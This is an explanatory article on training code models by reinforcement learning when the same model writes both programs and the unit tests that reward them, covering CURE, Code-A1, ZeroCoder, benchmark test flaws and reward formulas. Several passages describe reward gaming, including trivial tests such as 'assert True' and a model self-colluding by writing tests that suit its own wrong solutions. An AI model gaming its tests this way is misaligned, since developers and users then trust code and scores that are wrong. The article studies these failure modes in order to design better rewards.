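# Training code models on tests they write themselves

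## What does it mean for one model to write both the solution and the test?

A code model is a language model that writes programs. After its initial training, developers often improve it by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a programming task many times, a computer runs each attempt against a set of tests, and a training algorithm makes the attempts that passed more likely. People usually supply the tests, and good tests are expensive. Since about 2025, several research groups have let the model under training write tests as well, so it acts as both a coder that writes solutions and a tester that writes tests. A unified loop is an arrangement in which the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both the solutions and the tests used to reward them. The obvious worry is that the model now supplies the evidence for its own reward. Most published experiments use open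 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and their results may not carry over to larger models.

### One task, three programs, four tests

In most of these loops, a unit test is simply an input paired with an expected output. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts a solution as passing when it runs on the input without an error and its output matches the expected one. In Python, such a test is usually an assertion, a line that raises an error if a condition is false.

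Take the task "return the second largest distinct value" of a list x, and three attempts at it:

- Program A returns `sorted(set(x))[-2]`. It removes duplicates, sorts what is left and takes the second item from the end. This is correct.
- Program B returns `sorted(x)[-2]`. It forgets to remove duplicates, so it is wrong whenever the maximum repeats.
- Program C returns the maximum.

The tester writes four tests:

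- t1: `f([1,2,3]) == 2`
- t2: `f([5,5,3]) == 3`
- t3: `f([5,5,3]) == 5`
- t4: `assert True`

Running every program on every test gives a table of passes and failures, the execution matrix:

| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (correct) | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| B (wrong on repeats) | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| C (returns maximum) | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Tests t2 and t3 have the same input but different expected outputs. Someone who overlooked the word "distinct" would write both program B and t3. If one model writes the solution and the test, both can contain the same misreading, and B then passes t3 because they are wrong in the same way. This shared error can occur without any incentive to produce it.

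A and B each pass three tests, and C passes two. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one that passes the most tests, so it cannot distinguish the correct program, A, from B here.

A valid test is one that every correct solution passes. Tests t1, t2 and t4 are valid, and t3 is not. A discriminating test is a valid test that some incorrect solutions fail. Of the incorrect solutions B and C, only C fails t1, but both fail t2. A trivial test is one that nearly every program passes, and t4 is the extreme case.

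In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same spread with three model-written tests for one problem: a test with a wrong answer, a correct test so easy that careless code passes it, and a correct test that demands more. They also point out that writing a good test can be much easier than solving the problem. For example, a person can see that the second largest distinct value in [5,5,3] is 3 without devising an algorithm. This is the main reason to hope that a model can check work it cannot yet do reliably. But in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was markedly worse at writing tests than at writing solutions, which they attribute largely to a scarcity of good test-writing examples in fine-tuning data.

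No experiment can run a test against every correct solution, so researchers often check a test's validity against a reference solution, a program they take as correct. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) calls for test suites that are sound for the reference solution and that expose plausible wrong programs. However, a reference solution can pass a test that rejects other correct programs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, gives the example of sorting objects when some have equal keys. A test that requires one particular order among the equal ones rejects correct programs if the task never specified that order. The running task has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify what should happen for [5,5], which has no second distinct value. Program A crashes on that input, and another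 correct program might return `None`. A test that requires either behaviour is invalid, even if the reference solution passes it.

How discriminating a test looks also depends on which wrong programs it is run on. In mutation testing, a tool creates wrong programs by making small faulty changes to copies of a program, and a test's mutation score is the share of those copies that fail it. Suppose the tool makes three copies of program A, one with the index −2 changed to −1, one with it changed to −3, and one without the call to `set`. The two copies with a changed index fail t1, but the copy without `set` is program B and passes, so t1 scores 2/3. All three copies fail t2, which scores 1, and all three pass t4, which scores 0.

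A high mutation score does not make a test valid. The nonsense test `f([1,2,3]) == 99` scores 1, but it also rejects program A. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs the mutation score with a separate reward for tests that a probably correct solution passes.

### How test results change the weights

In each round of training, the coder samples several solutions to a task, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) runs them against the tests. A rule turns the passes and failures into a number, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make solutions with higher rewards more likely.

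The simplest reward rule gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. On hard tasks this can leave every sample with 0, so many developers use the pass rate, the fraction of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules in controlled experiments. Pass rates gave a training signal more often but did not reliably produce better final models. The updates did not consistently make the model more likely to write programs that pass every test.

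Most of the loops discussed here use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or something close to it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, relies on a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each sample with the others from the same prompt. If a group of samples has rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of sample i is

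advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a sample gets that sample's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. A cap limits how much a single update gains from changing a token's probability.

Suppose the group is programs A, B and C. Tests t1 and t2 can play the part of trusted tests, which come from outside the loop and which researchers take as correct. The same three programs then get very different lessons, depending on which tests set the reward:

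| Tests and rule | Rewards of A, B, C | Advantages of A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t1 and t2, pass rate | 1, 0.5, 0 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| all four, pass rate | 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 | +0.71, +0.71, −1.41 |
| all four, must pass every test | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| t4 alone, pass rate | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Training favours A when it uses only the trusted tests, but with all four tests it pushes equally toward A and the wrong program B. If a program must pass every test to earn a reward, none can, because t2 and t3 contradict each other.

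As the last two rows show, GRPO does not update the weights when all rewards in a group are equal, because every advantage is then zero. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO, deals with this by sampling extra prompts and discarding those on which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. In a unified loop, the tester alone can cause the problem by writing only tests like t4, which give the best and worst solutions the same reward. Fan and colleagues note that a matrix of nearly all passes or nearly all failures has this effect, since the rewards they compute from it become almost constant.

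The tester learns by the same formula. Its tests form their own group, and each test's reward depends on which programs passed it. Choosing this reward is harder than choosing one for solutions. Rewarding a test whenever programs pass it would make t4 ideal, while rewarding it whenever they fail would make `f([1,2,3]) == 99` ideal. A sensible reward requires an estimate of which programs should pass, which trusted tests can provide. Without trusted tests, the loop needs a selector, a rule that picks the probably correct solutions from the execution matrix alone. On the matrix above, a selector that only counts passes would pick both A and B.

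### From choosing programs to training on them

Researchers first used self-written tests to choose among finished programs. In CodeT, Chen and colleagues had a single pre-trained model write both the solutions and the tests for each problem, then picked an answer based on which solutions and tests agreed, without any training. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, this raised the share that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the far harder competition problems of CodeContests, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning from unit tests had already begun by then. *CodeRL* (2022) based its reward on unit-test results, and *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) added automatically generated tests to this kind of training. In 2024, CodeDPO turned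 a model's own tests into training data, though Lin and colleagues object that its results could be no better than the tests the model started with. In 2025, several groups trained the tester along with the coder. Lin and colleagues did this in Sol-Ver by fine-tuning one model on solutions and tests that agreed, and on preferences between passing and failing ones. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in CURE. Self-written tests are also still used without training. *CoSPlay* (2026) repairs and prunes a pool of self-written solutions and a pool of self-written tests while the model is answering.

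### Shared weights, visible code and outside truth

Papers use "self-play", "co-evolution" and "label-free" for quite different arrangements. Three independent questions help distinguish them: whether the coder and the tester share weights, whether the tester sees the candidate code, and what external ground truth training still uses.

When the coder and tester share weights, one model usually switches roles by prompt. In ZeroCoder, Fan and colleagues use one prompt to ask the model for a program and another to ask for assert statements that would verify a program. Training the model as a tester therefore also changes it as a coder. Other systems use two models. *RM-RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which a test generator learns to catch a code generator's bugs while the code generator learns to satisfy the tests. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also train two models with opposed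 rewards. With separate weights, the tester no longer gains when the coder does well, but the two models can still misunderstand a problem in the same way. In Code-A1, both start from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights.

Black-box test writing uses only the task description, while white-box test writing also uses the candidate solution. A tester that reads program B can notice that nothing removes duplicates and write t2 to expose the bug. But it can also trace B on [5,5,3], get 5, and write t3 to expect that output. In the Code-A1 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a single model that sees its own solutions will self-collude, earning reward the easier way by writing tests that suit those solutions instead of checking them. They keep their own one-model baseline black-box for that reason.

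Sol-Ver is partly black-box and partly white-box. Lin and colleagues formally define the tester as seeing the code, but in their pipeline the model predicts each expected output from the description and the input. They use the code afterwards to select the tests that cover the most branches.

The labels are most misleading about whether training relies on an outside source of truth. CURE does train "without any ground-truth code", but every training task comes with trusted tests, which decide the coder's reward and mark each solution as correct or incorrect. Liang and colleagues use CURE as an example of a system that has reference supervision but no reference solution. *ACE* (2026) also keeps trusted tests. Its single model writes both solutions and hostile inputs, which have no expected outputs and are meant to make programs fail when they run.

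Other systems use a reference solution to determine the correct outputs. Code-A1 runs each generated input through one and corrects the tester's predicted output where it is wrong. On the running example, this would turn t3 into t2, and B would lose its undeserved pass. *ATGen* (2025), which trains a tester to find faults in buggy programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also uses a reference solution to verify expected outputs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) relies on existing software instead. One model plants a bug in a real codebase and then repairs it, and tests that come with the bug determine whether the repair is correct.

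The main form of ZeroCoder uses no outside source of correct answers in its training loop, and one variant uses as few as 10 labelled examples. Groups that train models this way still measure their results with trusted benchmark tests, and they start from models already trained on large amounts of human code.

| System | Do coder and tester share weights? | Does the tester see the candidate code? | Outside truth in the loop |
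| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeT, Chen and colleagues | yes, with no training | no | none |
| Sol-Ver, Lin and colleagues | yes | only when selecting tests | none |
| CURE, Wang and colleagues | yes | no | trusted tests for every task |
| ZeroCoder, Fan and colleagues | yes | no | none, or about 10 labelled examples |
| *ACE* | yes | no, it writes inputs from the task | trusted tests |
| Self-play SWE-RL, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* | yes | it sees the codebase but not the repair | the codebase before the bug |
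| UTRL, as in *RM-RF* and Liang and colleagues | no | no | reference solution |
| Code-A1, Wang and colleagues | no | yes | reference solution |

Code-A1 differs from its own one-model baseline both in whether the solver and tester share weights and in whether the tester sees the code, so we can't tell from a gap between their scores alone which difference mattered. CURE and ZeroCoder are easier to compare. Both use one model and black-box tests, and the largest difference between them is that CURE has trusted tests for every training task, although their reward formulas also differ. Their models are similar in size, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters for CURE and 1.5, 4 and 7 billion for ZeroCoder.

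## What is wrong with the tests that people supply?

Most programming tasks have no tests, and where a suite (the set of tests for one task) does exist, wrong programs often pass it. Wang and colleagues give both problems as reasons for building Code-A1. Many suites also reject correct programs, and adding tests can make that worse.

### Few tasks come with tests

Task descriptions and programs are plentiful. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) started from about 124,000 Python questions with solutions, taken from three public datasets. The largest dataset it cites that includes tests, TACO, has 25,000 problems, all from competition websites.

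Competition organisers write thorough tests but mostly keep them private. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) notes that Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that the human-written tests could not be collected for most problems. A researcher can submit a program to such a site and get a verdict, but this is far too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs a verdict on every sample.

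### Wrong programs that pass

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured the second gap on HumanEval, which had an average of 9.6 tests per task. Its tool, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs per task, altered these mechanically to get many more, and ran a reference solution to find the expected outputs. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per task. On it, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. In one task, ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the sorted common elements of two lists. Its program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which loses the order, but still passed every original test.

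The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 tests per task that together caught the same known errors as the full set, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them, close to its score on the full set.

Competition datasets have the same weakness. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* estimated that extra generated tests and filtering cut the false-positive rate of its CodeContests dataset from 62% to 4%. He and colleagues later treated each suite as a classifier and compared its verdicts with official ones. Precision is the share of passing programs that are really correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that pass. Their own suite, HardTests, did best on precision, but it still let many wrong programs through on hard problems:

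| Suite | Precision / recall, programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Precision, same model, hardest problems | Precision, programs by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests (partly re-created) | 51.6 / 86.0 | 10.8 | 84.7 |
| TACO | 61.0 / 79.0 | 17.8 | 87.8 |
| HardTests | 79.2 / 91.7 | 55.9 | 93.2 |
| HardTests, only the inputs a model wrote directly | 42.4 / 92.3 | 8.0 | 80.9 |

Precision depends on the coder as well as the suite. A weaker coder writes more wrong programs, so a larger share of its passing programs are wrong. Of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the TACO tests on the hardest problems, fewer than one in five were correct. Most experiments on self-written tests use models of about that size or smaller.

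It is less clear how much this harms training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. One arm used the original tests, about 3 per task, and the other used about 105 generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but after 400 steps the two arms differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and could confirm that 47.57% were wrong. The untrained model already made the same errors, so training seems to have preserved them rather than introduced them.

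He and colleagues found a larger difference with Qwen3-4B, which solved 38.5% of 105 test problems in a single attempt before training. Training with TACO's tests lowered that to 37.0%, and training with HardTests on the same problems raised it to 39.4%. But the gap between the two trained models is fewer than three problems. Researchers have good measurements of how often incorrect programs pass the tests, but not of how much this harms the trained model.

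### Correct programs that fail

By the recall figures, TACO's tests rejected about a fifth of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct programs. Adding tests can raise the share of correct programs rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests for one problem cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the pass rate of solutions labelled correct from 100% to 80.52%. Some generated tests for other problems used inputs that the task description had ruled out.

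Tests from real software have this fault too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from public Python projects. The model receives a description of an issue, and its change must pass tests that came with the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI had picked the 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the audit implies that at least 16% of the 500 tasks are faulty.

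In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one implementation. For example, the tests for a change to the Python tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, the tests for one task from the mathematics library SymPy cover three bugs, but its description covers only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

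OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. These totals also include tasks with the opposite fault, tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

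These two sets are benchmarks, but developers build training tasks from GitHub in much the same way. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training tasks whose tests check something unrelated to the description, or expect a typo in the output. In *SPECGUARD*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) collected 22 real cases from recent GitHub projects in which the tests conflict with the intended behaviour. A program can pass such tests only by departing from the task. GRPO then makes a correct program less likely whenever it fails and another sample in its group passes.

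### Why a fixed suite teaches less as the model improves

Suppose GRPO samples eight programs for a task and rewards each one that passes every test. If each program passes with probability p, all eight pass with probability p⁸, which is 0.4% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. When all eight pass, the task has no effect on the weights. A group with a single failure still gives a strong signal, but such groups become rare as p approaches 1.

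This can happen while many of the programs are still wrong. Suppose the supplied suite for the running task contains only t1, `f([1,2,3]) == 2`. Programs A and B both pass it. Once the model writes only A and B, every reward is 1 and learning on this task stops, even if half the programs are B. Adding t2 would separate them again. But if all eight programs are correct, no valid test can separate them, and the model needs a harder task.

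Developers usually deal with this by discarding easy tasks, which makes the shortage worse. Before training, *Rufus-Air* (2026) removes every problem that the starting model solves in all four samples, and does not repeat the filter as the model improves. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) keeps only problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solves in 20% to 90% of ten attempts, which leaves about 3,300 of 11,636. Tasks that the model never solves give no signal either, and not all of them are difficult. The Qwen Team found that unclear instructions or unsuitable tests were much more common among never-solved tasks. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

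### Tests from a stronger model or a reference solution

The usual way to get more tests is to have a different, stronger model write them. For AceCoder's training set, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question and "imagine" about 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so they had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program per question and deleted every test that the program failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 of the 124,006 questions, with about 16 tests each.

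This filter is reliable only if the program behind it is correct. If the stronger model wrote program B for the running task, the filter would delete the correct test, t2, and keep the wrong one, t3. A training set made this way can pass the stronger model's misreadings on to the model in training.

Even so, such tests can be useful. Zeng and colleagues report that 80 training steps raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's HumanEval+ score by more than 25%. When they started from the instruction-tuned version of that model, the average gain across benchmarks was only 0.7 points, so part of the larger gain may be skill that ordinary tuning also provides.

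KodCode goes further and has models produce the questions, solutions and tests. *SecPI* (2026) describes it as the largest fully synthetic open dataset of its kind, with 487,000 problems. GPT-4o's pass rate on each problem is between 0.1 and 1, so it solved every one at least some of the time. Researchers sometimes treat KodCode's tests as if people had written them. Wang and colleagues trained Code-A1 on 9,688 KodCode questions and describe the tests in their comparison run as human-annotated, which does not fit *SecPI*'s description of the dataset as fully synthetic.

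According to *CodeScaler* (2026), KodCode validates its generated tests automatically and requires them to exercise every branch of the solution. But tests that cover every branch can still miss wrong programs. Program A is a single line with no branches, so t1 alone covers it completely, yet program B also passes t1. *rStar-Coder* (2025) checks tests and solutions for new problems against each other, and *CodeScaler* notes that the hardest tests rarely survive this check.

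A small share of wrong expected outputs can also spoil many suites. *X-Coder* (2026) reports an error rate of 5.27% per test in its synthetic data. If errors were independent, more than half of all 15-test suites would contain at least one wrong test, and an all-or-nothing reward would give every correct program 0 on those suites. *X-Coder* reduces this effect by rewarding the fraction of tests passed. All eight programs in a group are also scored on the same suite, so an error cancels out if it lowers every score equally, but not if it favours one kind of wrong program.

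Starting from reference solutions avoids much of this guesswork. For HardTests, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to write inputs and input-generating programs, then ran up to eight human-written solutions to get the outputs. They accepted the outputs when two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The model calls cost $0.23 per problem, or roughly $6,000 for all 26,600 problems. A bigger drawback is that the method needs human solutions, which only 68% of the problems they collected had. *PaCoRe* (2026) also checks its model-written tests against correct solutions, and against incorrect submissions that the tests should reject.

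### The oracle problem

Test inputs are much easier to get than expected outputs. A short program can produce thousands of lists for the running task, but someone must still know that [5,5,3] should give 3 and not 5. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any source of the right answer.

People also make mistakes when they write the reference solutions that define correct output. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One defective solution, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets.

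Self-written tests remove the shortage of tests, because the tester can write a suite from any task description and add new tests as the coder improves. Whether those tests catch more wrong programs depends on the inputs the tester chooses. In the last row of the table above, GPT-4o wrote the inputs directly, as testers in these loops usually do, and human solutions supplied the correct outputs. Still, fewer than half of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing programs were correct.

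Self-written tests do not solve the oracle problem. HumanEval+ and HardTests take their expected outputs from human programs, and AceCoder checks its expected outputs with a stronger model. In a unified loop, the expected outputs come from the model being trained. Unless developers add trusted tests or a reference solution, the loop has no independent check on whether t2 or t3 is right.

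## How are both roles trained when some trusted tests exist?

A few trusted tests per task can be enough to train the tester as well as the coder, as in CURE (Wang et al., 2025). The trusted tests show which of the coder's programs are correct, and those programs then show which of the tester's tests are correct. The tester can write tests on inputs that the trusted tests don't cover, and nobody has to supply a reference solution.

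### One round of CURE

For each training task, one model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests from the task description. As the tester, the model is prompted to write tests that separate correct code from incorrect code, with inputs it can handle reliably and expected outputs it works out step by step. A sandbox runs every solution on the 16 new tests and the task's trusted tests, producing one execution matrix with a row for each solution and a column for each test.

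A solution's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. Self-written tests don't affect this reward, so the coder can't raise it by writing lenient tests. Wang and colleagues count a solution as correct only if it passes every trusted test, and they reward each self-written test according to which correct and incorrect solutions pass it. A GRPO-style update uses the 16 solutions to adjust the model's weights, and a second update uses the 16 tests to adjust the same weights.

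A trusted test gives the expected output for only one input. CURE uses the coder's own programs that pass the trusted tests in place of a reference solution, which would give the expected output for any input. If program A passes the trusted tests and returns 3 on [5,5,3], then t2 looks valid and t3 does not. The ground truth still comes from the trusted tests that accompany each of the roughly 4,500 training problems, which are all easier problems from CodeContests.

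### Why more tests help only when μ is positive

Wang and colleagues want a correct solution to pass more self-written tests than an incorrect one, because best-of-N then picks the correct one. To turn this into a reward for a single test, they describe the tests with three probabilities:

- p_u is the probability that a self-written test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that an incorrect solution passes a correct test.
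- p_00 is the probability that an incorrect solution passes an incorrect test.

In the last two, the first digit stands for the solution and the second for the test, and 0 means incorrect. Under the model's assumptions, a correct solution passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one.

Now run one correct and one incorrect solution on the same test. The correct solution moves one point ahead if the test is correct and the incorrect solution fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). It falls one point behind if the test is incorrect and the incorrect solution passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise the two tie. The expected lead per test is therefore

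μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

Over m independent tests, the expected lead is mμ, while the typical random variation grows only with the square root of m. If μ is positive, the probability that the correct solution wins therefore approaches 1 as m grows. If μ is negative, as it can be when solutions and tests share a mistake, adding tests makes the wrong solution more likely to win.

μ can be positive even when most of the tests are incorrect. After 100 steps of CURE training, a 14-billion-parameter model had a p_01 of 36.5% and a p_00 of 9.1%. With those values, μ is positive as long as more than about 12.5% of the tests are correct. p_00 is low because an incorrect test usually expects some arbitrary wrong answer, and an incorrect program seldom returns that same answer. But these are averages, and p_00 can be far higher for a particular program and task.

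According to Wang and colleagues, the theorem also bounds the probability that the correct solution fails to win after m tests, which is at most exp(−μ²m/8). Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value. The lead on one test lies between −1 and 1, a range of 2, but the proof treats the range as 4. With the true range, the inequality gives exp(−μ²m/2). The published bound is valid but requires four times as many tests for the same guarantee. For μ = 0.5, a 95% guarantee takes 96 tests instead of 24.

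Both bounds compare one correct solution with one incorrect solution, whereas best-of-16 needs a correct solution to beat every incorrect one. They also assume independent tests, but tests from a single model tend to repeat the same inputs and errors.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, directly measured the effect of adding tests. For each HumanEval+ problem, they sampled 200 solutions from one model and 100 tests from another, and kept the solution that passed the most tests. With GPT-4o writing the tests, adding more of them raised the share of problems solved by 11 percentage points when Llama 3 8B wrote the solutions and by 5 when Llama 3 70B did. The gains were larger on harder problems. Single tests by Gemma 2 27B were much worse than those by Llama 3.1 70B, but with 100 tests each, the two did about equally well.

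This is what a positive μ predicts, but accuracy stayed well below 100%. A single test by Llama 3.1 8B judged 60.0% of solutions correctly, and 100 tests together judged 74.2% correctly. The 100 tests rejected fewer correct solutions than a single test but accepted more incorrect ones (20.4% against 13.7%). Independent errors would probably have cancelled out more fully. Unlike CURE's testers, the testers in this experiment also saw the candidate solution, which may have led them to repeat its mistakes.

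### The reward for a single test

To calculate a test's reward, Wang and colleagues estimate μ from its column of the matrix. If every correct solution passes the test, they treat it as correct and give it one point for each incorrect solution that fails it. If at least one correct solution fails the test, it loses one point for each incorrect solution that passes it.

In the running example, A is correct and B and C are not. The table compares CURE's reward with a simpler one that gives 1 to a test if all correct solutions pass it and 0 otherwise. The brackets show the advantages calculated from each set of rewards using GRPO's formula.

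| Test | Does A pass? | Incorrect programs that pass | CURE reward | Simple reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t2 | yes | none | 2 (+1.18) | 1 (+0.58) |
| t1 | yes | B | 1 (+0.51) | 1 (+0.58) |
| t4 | yes | B, C | 0 (−0.17) | 1 (+0.58) |
| t3 | no | B, C | −2 (−1.52) | 0 (−1.73) |

The simple reward gives the trivial test t4 the same score as t2. Since t4 is also much easier to write, a tester trained this way can drift toward writing tests that check nothing. CURE's reward encourages tests like t2 and slightly discourages tests like t4.

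Wang and colleagues tried the simple reward on the 14-billion-parameter model. After 100 steps, incorrect solutions passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones. With CURE's reward, the figures were 36.5% and 9.1%. If 70% of the tests were correct in both cases, μ would be 0.36 with the simple reward and 0.42 with CURE's. The number of tests needed for a given guarantee scales with 1/μ², so the simple reward would require about a third more tests.

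CURE's reward is only as reliable as the trusted suite that labels the solutions. Suppose the suite contains only t1. B then counts as correct, so t2 appears to reject a correct program. The reward for t2 falls from 2 to 0, while the reward for t1 stays at 1. The tester is therefore rewarded less for writing the test that would catch what the suite misses. Many competition suites have such gaps, so this probably happens in practice.

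Equation 4, as printed in the paper, does not produce the rewards in the table above. It checks whether all correct solutions pass by multiplying a factor for every solution, but the factor for an incorrect solution is 0, so a single incorrect solution makes the whole product 0. If there are no incorrect solutions, the formula multiplies the product by the number of incorrect solutions, which is 0. The formula therefore gives t2 a reward of 0, t1 a reward of −1, and both t3 and t4 a reward of −2. The nonsense test `f([1,2,3]) == 99`, which every program fails, would tie with t2. The derivation in the appendix contains the same product. The paper's description in words fits a product over the correct solutions only, and the table uses that reading.

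A separate problem, which the appendix does not cover, arises when none of the 16 solutions to a task is correct, because there is then no correct solution to check the tests against. The product over correct solutions is empty, and an empty product is normally 1, so every test would count as correct. Setting it to 0 instead would lower every reward by the same amount and leave the advantages unchanged. Either way, a test that every program fails, such as `f([1,2,3]) == 99`, gets the best score. Wang and colleagues do not state whether training skips these tasks. There may have been many, because the 7-billion-parameter model before training solved only 21.2% of held-out problems from the same source in a single attempt.

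### What CURE's training changed

Wang and colleagues evaluated three models on five sets of problems: LiveBench, MBPP, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and Codeforces. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models together, test accuracy rose by an average of 37.8 points, one-shot code accuracy by 5.3 and best-of-16 accuracy by 9.0. The averages for each model over the five benchmarks, before and after training, are:

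| Model | Test accuracy (%) | One-shot code accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3 → 60.0 | 30.2 → 34.5 | 36.5 → 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2 → 82.9 | 35.8 → 42.1 | 45.2 → 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 → 78.5 | 63.4 → 64.9 | 69.0 → 70.8 |

Test accuracy measures whether tests are correct, not whether they are useful, so t4 would count as a success. The 7-billion-parameter model's tests did become more useful. Using them to choose among 16 solutions added 6.3 points to the model's one-shot accuracy before training and 11.3 points after. For Qwen3-4B, the gain was 5.6 points before training and 5.9 after, even though its test accuracy had risen by 26 points. The best-of-16 figures come from one run per benchmark, so small differences between them mean little.

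Qwen3-4B is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its training ran for 50 steps instead of 350, and its tester reward was modified to depend on length too. The modified reward considered only whether a test scored above its group's average, then gave higher rewards to shorter answers among the tests that did. A good test received a negative reward if its answer was longer than the median for good tests. This change shortened the model's test-writing answers to 64.8% of their former length, but it also removed the distinction between t1 and t2, since both score above the average in the running example. That may be one reason the model's selection improved so little.

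The trained 4-billion-parameter tester also helped other coders. GPT-4o-mini averaged 44.3% in a single attempt and 48.3% when its own tests were used to choose among 16 solutions. With the trained tester's tests, it reached 53.8%. Only the tests changed between the last two figures, so the 5.5-point gain comes from them. For the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was 1.8 points.

Wang and colleagues also used tests from this tester as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from training on trusted tests. They call this label-free reinforcement learning, but the tester had learned from trusted tests. The tester was also much better at programming, with a one-shot accuracy of 64.9% against 35.8% for the model being trained. The experiment is therefore closer to taking tests from a stronger model, as AceCoder does, than to having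 a model reward itself. Training with no trusted tests at any stage is a harder problem.

### ReVeal: using the tests to repair the program

In CURE, self-written tests train the tester and help choose among finished programs, but the coder never sees their results. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model use the results of its own tests to fix its code. The model writes a program and then tests for it, and a Python interpreter runs them. The results go into the model's context before it writes its next program. Training allows up to three of these turns. The main model has 32 billion parameters, more than most models in this field.

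This is white-box test writing, so the tester could copy program B's mistake into t3. A reference solution prevents this during training, because the interpreter runs a test on the program only if the reference solution passes it. If the reference solution fails, the model just learns that the test is wrong. After training there is no reference solution, so every test runs.

ReVeal combines three rewards:

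- The final program earns five times the fraction of trusted tests it passes, plus 1 for correct formatting or minus 1 for incorrect formatting. All of the model's text shares this reward.
- The first program earns its own pass rate on the trusted tests. Each later program earns the change in pass rate since the one before.
- Each set of tests earns the fraction of its tests that the reference solution passes.

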